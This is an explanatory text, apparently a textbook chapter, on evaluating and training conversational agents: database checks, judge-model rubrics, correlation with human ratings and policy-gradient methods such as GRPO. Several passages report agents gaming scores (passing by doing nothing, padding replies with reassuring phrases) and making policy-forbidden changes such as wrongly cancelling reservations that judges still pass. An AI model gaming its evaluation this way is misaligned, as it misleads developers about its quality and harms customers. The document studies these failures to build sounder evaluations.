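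A database check is weakest when the right outcome is no change. If a customer demands a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse and leave the records as they were, but an agent that ends the conversation immediately also leaves them unchanged and passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. An agent that outputs all the data passes 40% and 9.6%, respectively. An airline score of 45% is much less impressive next to these baselines, so developers should always report them.

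Some of the answer keys in *τ-bench* were wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a retail task whose key required exchanging a product for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids. An airline key required a $150 certificate for a delay, although the policy allowed one only after the customer had changed or cancelled the reservation. An agent that followed the policy would have failed both tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having problems of this kind or unclear instructions, and its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26. Cuadron and colleagues released a corrected set, and Sierra included many outside corrections in its March 2026 version of *τ-bench*.

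Text matching causes its own errors. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 112 conversations from *τ²-bench* and disagreed with the official verdict on 11. Eight of these were marked as failures but should have passed. In one, a customer who was cancelling two reservations asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent made every required change and correctly answered $708, but it failed because its message did not contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. The other three conversations should have failed, including one where a customer wanted to return two orders and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without trying to process the returns.

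The final state also reveals little about how the agent reached it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a finding by Rabinovich and colleagues that between 8% and 17% of the calls that changed the airline database broke the company's policy even though the final records were correct. For instance, an agent might make a change without first checking that the customer is entitled to it, and the customer turns out to be. *τ-bench* concedes that passing may be necessary but not sufficient for a good conversation. Even so, checking the final state is the best starting point when a task has one right outcome that a developer can write down, because an agent cannot pass just by claiming to have changed a record.

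### Learned metrics before judge models

In the late 2010s, researchers trained neural networks to score conversations that had no outcome to check. ADEM, which Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017, learned from human ratings to predict how a person would rate an agent's reply, given the conversation so far and a human reference reply. It needed a reference for every reply it scored. The reward models that now supply scores during training work similarly but don't need a reference.

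Mehri and Eskenazi's USR, from 2020, also needed no reference. One part measures how natural a reply is by hiding its words one at a time and using the language model RoBERTa to estimate how likely each hidden word was, given the rest. Another part is a network trained to tell the real next message in a conversation from one drawn at random. The probability it gives that the agent's reply is the real one serves as a score for relevance and interest. A bland reply such as "That's nice" fits almost anywhere, so it turns up among both the real and the random messages, and the network tends to give it a probability near 0.5.

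These parts are trained on ordinary conversations without any ratings, but Mehri and Eskenazi fitted the formula that combines them to ratings from annotators, who scored each reply on five qualities and overall. One annotator put most weight on naturalness, while another cared more about whether the reply used the facts provided. Mehri and Eskenazi suggested that developers could adjust the formula's weights for a particular application or person.

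USR matched people's ratings more closely than BLEU did, but Mehri and Eskenazi recommended it only for tuning a model during development and advised against using it to claim that one system was better than another. They also worried that an agent might score well only because it resembled the networks inside USR. Judge models can now rate the same qualities from written instructions, without being trained for the task, so neither metric is an obvious choice for a new project.

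### Judge models with rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with a scale for each. A judge model can use a rubric to score tone, clarity or tact, which databases don't record, and the developer can change the criteria by editing a paragraph. This makes a rubric the natural choice for open conversation. Scoring each conversation takes at least one model call, and often several.

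Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026), in *ToolTurns*, use a rubric to grade assistants that look things up with software tools. Each of their 2,620 conversations starts with a vague request, such as when "a big game" takes place, and continues with two further questions. The judge gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for each of five aspects, with a separate call for each, which comes to 13,100 calls per assistant. The overall score is a weighted sum:

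$$S = 0.30\,\text{correctness} + 0.20\,(\text{consistency} + \text{relevance} + \text{efficiency}) + 0.10\,\text{adaptability}$$

Two assistants can both score 0.70 even though few users would call them equally good. One gives the wrong date for the game but is perfect in every other respect (0 + 0.60 + 0.10). The other gives the right date and stays consistent and relevant, but wastes many tool calls and handles the user's clarifications badly (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.20).

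The 0.70 follows from the weights and is not a typical score for a wrong answer. Consistency in this rubric includes whether the assistant's claims agree with what the tools returned, so an invented date should lose marks there too. If the judge gave consistency a 0, the score would drop to 0.50. But some failed conversations do score highly. Gholami and colleagues also had a judge decide whether each request had succeeded, and one conversation scored 0.925 on the rubric even though all three of its requests failed. The assistant in that conversation was GPT-5.4-mini, which had the highest average rubric score of the nine models tested (0.817) but the second-lowest success rate (56.3%). Claude Opus 4.8 came second on the rubric (0.809) and succeeded on 69.6% of requests. Across all nine models, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.23.

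Part of the explanation is that an aspect's influence depends on both its weight and how much the models differ on it. Correctness ranged from 0.708 to 0.866, so its weight of 0.30 could separate two models by at most 0.047. Efficiency ranged from 0.433 to 0.696, so its weight of 0.20 could separate them by up to 0.053. The ranking therefore depended more on efficiency, even though the rubric gave correctness the largest weight. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest tool calls of any model.

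A judge can also be consistent but wrong. Im compared a judge's verdicts with database checks on 2,160 airline and retail conversations. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of conversations. Human annotators confirmed 11 cases in which the agent had made a change that the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation it should have left alone. These conversations ended smoothly, and the judge passed at least 10 of them, even when given the policy document. A stronger judge passed 6 without the policy document. With it, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. A simple rule that checked only whether the task called for a change and whether one had happened caught every case without any model call. However, the rule needs an answer key that shows whether a change was due, which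 a live service doesn't have.

The score also becomes unstable if the judge uses new criteria each time. The standard scoring program for the LiveMCPBench benchmark has a model write new criteria for every task on every run. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same assistant on the same 95 tasks 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. The assistant's behaviour also varied between runs, so only part of that spread comes from the judge, but a developer can remove one source of variation by setting the rubric in advance.

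### Reweighting or gating

One remedy for the 0.70 is to give correctness more weight. If its weight is $w$, a wrong answer that is otherwise perfect scores $1 - w$, and a right answer that fails on everything else scores $w$. Every fully right answer therefore beats every fully wrong one only when $w$ exceeds 0.5. At a weight of 0.6, the two scores are 0.40 and 0.60. Partial errors remain a problem, because an answer that is half right and otherwise perfect scores 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70, which beats the 0.60 for the fully right answer.

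A stricter method is a gate, which sets the whole score to 0 if correctness falls below some level, say 0.75, and applies the weights only to answers that pass. A softer version rescales the weighted score for the other aspects to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by correctness, so a wrong answer gets 0 and a half-right one gets at most 0.5. If the agent can change records, a forbidden change should have its own gate, because courtesy doesn't make up for cancelling the wrong flight.

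With a gate, one wrong correctness verdict from the judge can reduce a good conversation's score to zero, so it is better for a program to make that verdict wherever it can. Vaghasiya and colleagues built the Tool-Veritas benchmark on this principle. After each turn, a program checks facts such as whether the agent created a file or updated a record. A judge model grades only what the program cannot check, such as whether the agent explained itself clearly, and it cannot overrule a failed check. Over 70 tasks and six models, the benchmark's verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases. In the other 19, the benchmark failed a conversation that the expert would have passed. For a customer-service agent, a test that is too strict is safer than one that is too lenient, but it still misleads a developer comparing two agents.

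Strictness also makes training harder. If nearly all of a new model's answers are wrong, a gate gives nearly all of them 0, so near misses score the same as nonsense. An assistant that admits a tool is broken may also get the same 0 as one that makes up a result, unless the rubric scores them differently. A developer might reasonably use a gate to decide which model to release and a multiplied score to train it. Gholami and colleagues avoid this choice by reporting success and dialogue quality separately, which works well for evaluation, but a training program eventually needs a single number.

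The table compares the options. The entries for gaming are rough judgements that assume an agent trained directly on the score.

| Score | Cost | What it covers | Reference needed | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU and other overlap measures | Almost none | Wording | A human reply for every message | Easy, with common words and stock phrases |
| PARADISE | User surveys at first, then low | Task success, length, repairs | An answer key for each task | Moderate, for example by leaving errors uncorrected to avoid repairs |
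| MultiWOZ combined score | Low | Suitable venue, requested details, wording | A user goal for each conversation and human replies | Easy, by mentioning every detail in formulaic replies |
| Final database check | Moderate, for a simulated customer and a working database | Outcome and required facts | The expected database for each task | Hard if a change is due, easy if the right outcome is no change |
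| ADEM | Human ratings at first, then low | Overall quality of single replies | A human reply for every message | Moderate, by exploiting errors in the trained network |
| USR | Some ratings to set the weights, then low | Naturalness, relevance and interest of single replies | None | Moderate, and easier for agents that resemble its networks |
| Judge model with a weighted rubric | One or more model calls per conversation | Anything the rubric describes | None, though an answer key helps | Moderate, with fluent and economical wrong answers |
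| Program checks as gates, then a judge model | Highest, since it needs both | Outcome first, then quality | The expected outcome for each task | Harder, because style cannot make up for a failed check |

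## Testing the score against human judgement

Developers can check how well an automatic score agrees with human judgement by having people rate a sample of replies or conversations, scoring the same sample with the metric, and computing the correlation between the two sets of numbers. The result depends on the type of correlation, whether each data point is a single reply or a whole system, and what was in the sample.

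### Three correlations

Pearson's $r$ measures how closely the points lie along a straight line. With $x_i$ for the human rating of reply $i$, $y_i$ for its metric score, and bars for averages, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. Spearman's $\rho$ is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so it depends only on the order of the replies. Kendall's $\tau$ looks at every pair of replies. If $C$ pairs are in the same order for the metric as for people, and $D$ pairs are in the opposite order, then with $n$ replies and no ties

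$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose people rate five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the metric's scores for them are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9. Nine of the ten pairs of replies are in the same order on both scales, and only the third and fourth replies are reversed. Pearson's $r$ is 0.86, Spearman's $\rho$ is 0.90, and Kendall's $\tau$ is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.80. If the last reply's score were 9 instead of 0.9, $r$ would drop to 0.72 and the other two would stay the same. $\tau$ is usually lower than $\rho$ on the same data, so a $\tau$ of 0.8 in one paper may be as good a result as a $\rho$ of 0.9 in another.

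All three correlation coefficients are unaffected by a constant shift in the scores, so a judge model that gives every reply exactly one point more than people do still correlates perfectly with their scores.

### Ranking replies and ranking systems

A metric can rank systems correctly but be useless for telling good replies from bad ones. The table below uses invented data for three systems with four replies each. Each cell gives the human rating out of 10, followed by the metric score out of 100.

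| System | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 20 | 1 / 60 | 7 / 20 | 7 / 60 | 4 / 40 |
| B | 2 / 25 | 2 / 65 | 8 / 25 | 8 / 65 | 5 / 45 |
| C | 3 / 30 | 3 / 70 | 9 / 30 | 9 / 70 | 6 / 50 |

The system averages lie on a straight line, so the system-level correlation is 1. Across the 12 individual replies the correlation is 0.05, and within any one system it is 0. Something unrelated to quality, perhaps length, moves the metric by 40 points from one reply to the next. These swings cancel out in the averages, leaving only the small difference between systems.

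With enough replies, a developer could use this metric to choose between systems A and C, but using it as a reward for single replies would be a mistake. In system A, training on it would make reply 2, which people rated 1, more likely and reply 3, which people rated 7, less likely.

System-level correlations also tend to use very few data points. A metric that ranked three systems at random would get the whole order right one time in six. At the reply level, if the sample mixes replies from a terrible system with replies from a good one, a metric that can only tell the two systems apart will still show a fairly high correlation. Computing the correlation separately for each system avoids this.

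### The 2016 result on overlap metrics

By the mid-2010s, researchers were evaluating chatbots with BLEU and other overlap measures, mostly without checking the scores against human judgement. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) made that comparison using casual exchanges on Twitter and technical help chats about the Ubuntu operating system from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus.

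For each data set, the researchers took 20 conversations and five possible next replies to each. One reply was picked at random from the test set, three came from different dialogue systems, and a human wrote the fifth. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated all 100 replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness. The researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest. The median agreement between pairs of raters was a kappa of about 0.55.

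Three of the tested metrics, BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE, measure word overlap between two replies. BLEU was tested in four versions (BLEU-2 uses sequences of up to two words, BLEU-4 up to four). The other three use word embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. "Greedy" matches each word to its closest counterpart in the other reply, "average" compares the mean of each reply's embeddings, and "extrema" compares the most extreme values in each reply's embeddings.

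| Metric | Twitter, Spearman | Twitter, Pearson | Ubuntu, Spearman | Ubuntu, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Greedy | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.23 | 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
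| Extrema | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

With 100 replies, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Several metrics just manage that on Twitter and none does on Ubuntu. When the researchers split the human raters into two random halves, the Spearman correlation between the halves was about 0.95 on both data sets, so the replies did differ in ways that people could recognise. (The paper also gives a Pearson correlation of 1.0 between the halves. That looks like a slip, since a perfect straight line would make Spearman's figure 1 as well.)

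The sample ranged from random replies to human ones, which should have made it easier for the metrics to agree with human ratings. Even the best result on Twitter is less reliable than it looks. Removing punctuation and common words such as "the" cut BLEU-2's Spearman correlation from 0.36 to 0.20, although neither changes much about how good a reply is. BLEU-4 was above a billionth for only four examples, so its apparent agreement came from a smoothing constant that lets shorter matches affect the score. BLEU-1 also varied with length, averaging 0.17 for replies within about six words of the reference's length and 0.10 for the others, while the human ratings were practically the same (2.66 and 2.57).

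In one example, a Twitter user wrote that they had never felt sadder, and the embedding metrics wrongly gave a high score to the proposed reply "i know, i'm just so happy for you". The score was most likely high because the reply and the reference both contained the word "i", and because "happy" is close to "welcome", which was also in the reference.

The same embedding metrics gave clearly different average scores to whole systems. On Ubuntu, embedding average gave a neural retrieval system 0.650 and two keyword-based ones 0.536 and 0.571, each with a margin of error of 0.003. Such a narrow margin shows only that the metric would give a similar average on another sample, not that it measures quality. The ranking may still have been right, since Liu and colleagues didn't test whether people would rank the systems the same way.

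The study is small, with 20 conversations per data set and raters from one department, but later work supports its findings. Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, had two people rate replies in 20 conversations where each speaker had a short written persona. The average correlation between a person's ratings and BLEU, ROUGE or F1 ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Zhang and Traum also note that researchers still report these metrics as main results for personalized chatbots.

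### Perplexity and the Meena result

Liu and colleagues left out perplexity because researchers don't normally compute it reply by reply, and a system that picks its replies from a stored collection has no perplexity. Four years later, perplexity gave the best-known positive result in the field. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google (2020) trained several versions of a chatbot called Meena on public social-media conversations. Crowdworkers marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, and the researchers averaged the two percentages. A straight line relating this average to perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation between versions, a correlation of about −0.96 (negative because lower perplexity is better).

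The result compares whole systems, so it doesn't imply that a more probable reply is a better one. "I don't know", for example, is a fairly probable answer to almost anything. The result also comes from versions of one model trained on similar data in similar ways, so perplexity mostly reflects how much each version has learned. A version that has learned more tends to make more sense and be more specific.

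The relationship between perplexity and human judgement can break when developers change something other than the network. In the same paper, the best version of Meena scored 72% on the combined measure. Adding a filter and adjusting how the program chose tokens raised that to 79%, compared with 86% for people. The network and its perplexity stayed the same, but users would have found the chatbot noticeably better.

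Reinforcement learning trains a model to favour high-reward replies, which lowers the probability it gives to other things a person might have written. The model may then predict human conversation less accurately while people like its replies more.

The same problem came up in an argument about measuring AI capability in general. In OpenAI's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure for AI developers and as one basis for agreed limits on development. The logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's own code, which the models had not trained on, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki argues that striking new abilities, such as producing major results in mathematics, appeared as it fell. The post also lists weaknesses: developers use different data, perplexity doesn't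 correspond to any task people care about, and step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, he compared the losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

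| Model | Loss before further training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.08, which is close to zero and has the wrong sign. A limit based on loss would have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan attributes gaps like these to reinforcement learning, which can improve a model greatly after the loss has been measured. He also warns that a limit on loss could push developers to rely on reinforcement learning even more.

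Four models picked to make a point can't show that perplexity is uninformative in general. Both loss and capability improved greatly between GPT-3.5 and late 2026, although there were long periods when one changed without the other. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Neither side was measuring conversation, but dialogue developers face the same difficulty. Most of the work on a current chatbot happens after the stage that perplexity describes, so the Meena result supports watching perplexity while training one model on human text but gives little support for using it to choose between finished chatbots.

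### How well judge models agree with people

Judge models do best on narrow questions with a definite answer. Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025), in *Audio MultiChallenge*, tested voice assistants on 452 recorded conversations. For the last reply in each, a person wrote a short list of yes-or-no requirements, such as "Avoids mentioning leather products" when the user had ruled leather out earlier. People and six judge models then graded replies against all 1,712 requirements. The kappa between judge and human ranged from 0.765 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.873 for o4 Mini. This is high compared with the human raters in earlier sections, though those raters mostly had harder questions.

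The judge and human agreed on about 93% of requirements, and a conversation has 3.8 requirements on average. If disagreements are independent, the two would agree on every requirement in only about three quarters of conversations. The benchmark passes a reply only if it meets every requirement, so small errors on individual requirements matter more than the kappa suggests.

Broader scores can also agree closely with human judgement. In *MultiTalk* (2026), speech models play a named participant in long group conversations, and a judge model scores the transcript for qualities such as relevance, keeping track of who said what, and handling disagreement. On 100 samples, scores from the judge Gemma-4-31B had a Spearman correlation of 0.898 and a Kendall correlation of 0.787 with human scores. For a second judge, Qwen3.5-27B, the correlations were 0.846 and 0.700.

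Those 100 samples pool 20 from each of five speech models, some of which are easy for a judge to tell apart. Moshiko, for example, had been trained for English and averaged 0.36 out of 100 on the Chinese conversations in the full benchmark, while another model averaged 16.23. The correlation within each model might therefore be lower. A developer needs that figure when deciding which of one model's replies to reward.

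Zhang and Traum did compute correlations separately for each source of replies, and got much lower values. The average correlation was 0.44 between the two human raters, and ranged from 0.29 to 0.54 between a human and a judge model (o1 or DeepSeek-R1). Zhang and Traum call these correlations very high, which overstates them, but the judges did agree with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. But each correlation is based on only 20 replies. For a single correlation of 0.44, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.74, so we can't conclude from this study that a judge model is as good as a second human.

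Agreement also varies with the quality being judged. In *Conversational Education at Scale* (Pei, Ye and colleagues, 2025), language models played a teacher and a learner working through how-to guides, and two people rated 175 of the conversations on eight qualities. Judge models agreed with them more closely on clarity, coherence, relevance and progress through the guide than on depth, engagement, naturalness and truthfulness. Engagement is harder to judge because a transcript shows that a learner asked a question but not whether the question was worth asking. The weaker agreement on truthfulness is more surprising, because the judge had the guide to check against.

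The sampling probably lowered all these correlations. The researchers chose the 25 guides whose conversations the judges had scored highest, so the judges' scores were bunched together, as the psychiatrists' ratings had been. The human ratings were also lower and more spread out than the judges', which a correlation does not measure.

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), a study from the software company Sprinklr, compared human scores for 242 customer-service conversations with scores from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. On turn efficiency, a measure of wasted exchanges, the human averages were 0.76 to 0.97 times the models' averages. On user experience, the models' scores were about twice as high as the human scores. In one set of telecom conversations, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44 on this measure, while the three human annotators averaged 0.19 to 0.22. In the same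 set, GPT-4.1 scored much lower than the annotators on safety around actions that can't be undone, averaging about 0.18 compared with their 0.87 to 0.98.

These are ratios of averages, so they don't show whether the judges ranked individual conversations correctly. A judge that doubled every human score would still rank them perfectly, while one that scored at random around the human average would have a ratio of 1. Which error matters depends on how the scores are used. A judge that is equally generous to two agents can still be used to compare them, but its scores could mislead a company that releases any agent above a fixed score. If that threshold were 0.4 for user experience, this telecom agent would have passed on GPT-4.1's score but not on the score of any of the three people.

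### Position, length and self-preference

Some of a judge's errors follow a pattern, which makes them more dangerous than random ones, because averaging over more conversations doesn't remove them.

A judge has position bias if the order of two replies affects its verdict on them. A developer can test for this by running every comparison twice, with the order swapped the second time. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues did this with pairs of similar answers in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), and GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. The similar answers made the test hard, and the model is now long out of date, so the figure is no guide to current judges, but the method is easy to apply to any judge. A common remedy is to count a win only if the same reply wins in both positions. Zhang and Traum shuffled the replies instead. Shuffling stops position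 from favouring one system on average, but individual verdicts can still be wrong, and these would mislead a training program that learned from single comparisons.

Length is harder to deal with, because a longer reply may be better. With a checklist, a wordy reply also has more chances to mention whatever the list asks for. Gosai and colleagues tried to counter this with requirements that a reply leave something out, like the one about leather. They still found a strong, roughly linear relationship between a model's average reply length and the share of requirements it met. After reading replies from the highest-scoring family, Google's Gemini models, they concluded that these models scored well because they understood the conversation better, not because they padded their replies. That may be right, but an experiment would be stronger evidence. A developer could add sentences with no useful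 content to some replies, then check whether the judge scores them higher and whether people do. The human comparison matters because people also tend to prefer longer replies, as the crowdworkers did when they saw BlenderBot's long and short replies side by side.

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour text written by itself or related models. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and an early Claude model gave its own about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and Zheng and colleagues thought their data too limited to settle whether models prefer their own text. The risk is still a good reason not to let a model grade itself. In Pei and colleagues' experiments, the judge and the teacher were always the same model, so self-preference might explain some of the generous ratings, but the design gives no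 way to separate it from ordinary leniency.

Gosai and colleagues did not use as a judge any model they were testing that could read text. Their final judge, o4 Mini, was nevertheless made by OpenAI, which also made several of the voice models under test. Gemini models still took the top three places, so any favouritism towards OpenAI's models was too weak to put them first, though it could have narrowed the gap.

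### Replies written to raise the score

All these correlations come from replies that had been optimised little or not at all for the metric being tested. Goodhart's law applies here too, so even a very high correlation on ordinary replies may not hold once an agent is trained on the metric.

Suppose a judge's score equals a reply's true quality plus 0.25 points for every reassuring phrase in it. In ordinary replies, quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, the number of reassuring phrases has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are unrelated. The correlation between score and quality is then

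$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.25^2}} \approx 0.97$$

A model trained on this judge can gain 2 points by adding eight reassuring phrases to every reply. Raising the quality of its replies by two standard deviations would gain as much, but that is much harder to learn. Few developers would hesitate to train on a judge that correlates so well with human ratings, but the correlation was high only because the number of reassuring phrases hardly varied in the replies that people had rated.

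LAPDOG is a 2023 chatbot that looks up short stories to fill out its persona. Its developers trained it on BLEU, ROUGE and F1, and it beat a version without the stories on all three. Zhang and Traum found that the training program had been dropping lines from the conversations and assigning some to the wrong speaker, so they retrained both versions on complete conversations. LAPDOG then led only on F1 (18.1 to 17.2), and two people and two judge models gave it an average of 2.43 out of 5, compared with 2.71 for the simpler version. That difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that training on the metrics improved the replies. Overlap metrics hardly track quality even before a model trains on them, so this is a mild test of the problem. Metrics with high correlations, such as the 0.95 that Meta reported for its predictions of users' Love reactions, also need to be checked against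 human judgement once a model has trained on them.

Recomputing the correlation on the trained model's replies doesn't always reveal that the score is inflated. If every reply now contains eight reassuring phrases, the judge adds the same 2 points to each, and the correlation with quality rises to 1. The inflation is visible only when people rate replies from before and after training together. Their ratings will have stayed the same while the score rose by 2 points.

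## Turning a score into a gradient

The score of one finished conversation usually has no gradient, but the average score over all the replies a model might give does. Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability of reply $y$ after the conversation so far, $x$, and $r(x, y)$ for the reply's score. The average is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

Because the parameters $\theta$ appear only in the probabilities, a program can find the slope of $J$ by differentiating the probabilities and treating every score as a fixed number. The score therefore doesn't have to be differentiable, and it can come from a database, a judge model or a customer.

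With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and replies of 20 words, the sum has $10^{80}$ terms, which is too many to add up. Developers either estimate its gradient from a few sampled replies or replace it with another objective that they can compute.

### Likelihood training on selected conversations

The simplest approach uses the score only to choose the training data. A developer scores a collection of conversations, discards the low-scoring ones and runs ordinary likelihood training on the rest. Any score that can sort conversations will work, because it doesn't enter the gradient. But the model learns to imitate everything in the remaining conversations, including a clumsy question in an otherwise successful booking, and it learns nothing from the discarded ones.

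If people wrote the conversations, the model also never practises on its own text. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues named this problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). For example, a restaurant agent that has just confirmed the wrong day may have seen very few transcripts in which a member of staff made the same mistake and then corrected it.

An earlier remedy, Data as Demonstrator (DAD), replaces some of the human's words with the model's own during training. The model is still trained to predict the next word from the human text, which can produce nonsense. In Ranzato and colleagues' example, the human wrote "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk" so far. The human's fifth word is "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" twice.

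A cleaner fix is to have the model write complete replies, score them, and train it on the good ones by maximum likelihood. The model then learns from its own text, and the targets fit the text before them. If good replies score 1, bad replies score 0, and all of them come from the current model, this training moves the parameters in the same average direction as the simplest policy-gradient method.

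### The policy gradient

The derivation takes two steps. Differentiating $J$ gives a sum of scores multiplied by slopes of probabilities. The slope of $\log p$ is the slope of $p$ divided by $p$, so each $\nabla p$ can be rewritten as $p\,\nabla \log p$:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

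The last expression is an average over replies that the model writes. A program can estimate it by sampling a reply, obtaining its score, and multiplying the score by the gradient that likelihood training would use for that reply. This method is called REINFORCE and dates from 1992. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) notes that the method requires only that the probabilities vary continuously with the parameters, and no gradient has to pass back through the score or the sampled text.

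The same holds for a whole conversation. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of the agent's tokens and of the replies from the user and the database. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The terms for the user and the database don't contain the agent's parameters, so their slopes are zero and the program doesn't need a formula for how users behave.

The one condition, which *REAL* (2026) states explicitly, is that the reward must not depend on the parameters being trained. If a model's own probabilities are part of its reward, the derivative has an extra term.

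Suppose an agent has only two possible replies. Reply A books a table for eight o'clock and reply B books it for seven, as the customer asked. The model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, and the rewards are 0 and 1. The average reward is then simply B's probability, 0.4. The model computes these probabilities by applying softmax to one raw score for each reply, also known as a logit. The slope of the average reward with respect to B's logit is

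$$p_B(1 - p_B)(r_B - r_A) = 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 1 = 0.24$$

and for A's logit it is −0.24. Moving each logit by its slope raises B's probability from 0.40 to 0.52.

If B starts with a probability of 0.001, the slope is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001. The same step then raises B's probability to only 0.001002, even though B still outscores A by the same amount. In practice, learning is even slower, because the program must sample B before it can learn B's score, which happens on average once in 1,000 attempts. Policy gradients are therefore much better at making an occasional good reply common than at finding one that the model almost never writes.

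### Baselines and groups

REINFORCE's gradient estimates are correct on average but vary a lot. In the example where A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4, sampling B gives an estimate of 0.6 for the slope on B's logit, and sampling A gives 0 because its reward is 0. The average is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is the true slope, but neither estimate is close to it.

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward helps:

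$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - b)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward doesn't change the average gradient estimate. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their slopes add up to 0, and multiplying them all by the same $b$ still gives 0. With the average reward of 0.4 as the baseline, a sampled B gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and a sampled A gives (−0.4) × (−0.4) = 0.16. The average estimate is still 0.24, but the standard deviation drops from 0.29 to 0.10. A sampled A is now informative too, because its reward is below average and its probability should fall.

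The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Some methods, such as the widely used PPO, train a second network to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, samples several replies to the same prompt and compares them with each other. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the laboratory that introduced the method, notes that the second network is typically as large as the model being trained, so doing without it is a considerable saving. For a group of $G$ replies, the advantage of reply $i$ is

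$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Say a group of five contains three copies of A and two of B. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the advantage is 1.22 for each B and −0.82 for each A. Training therefore makes B more probable and A less probable.

The full GRPO objective multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the reply's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that wrote it. Once the ratio passes a set limit in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the objective. This lets a developer take several gradient steps on one group of replies without changing the model too much. A KL penalty also lowers the objective as the model moves away from a reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, explains that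 developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than earlier methods, because a reply's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

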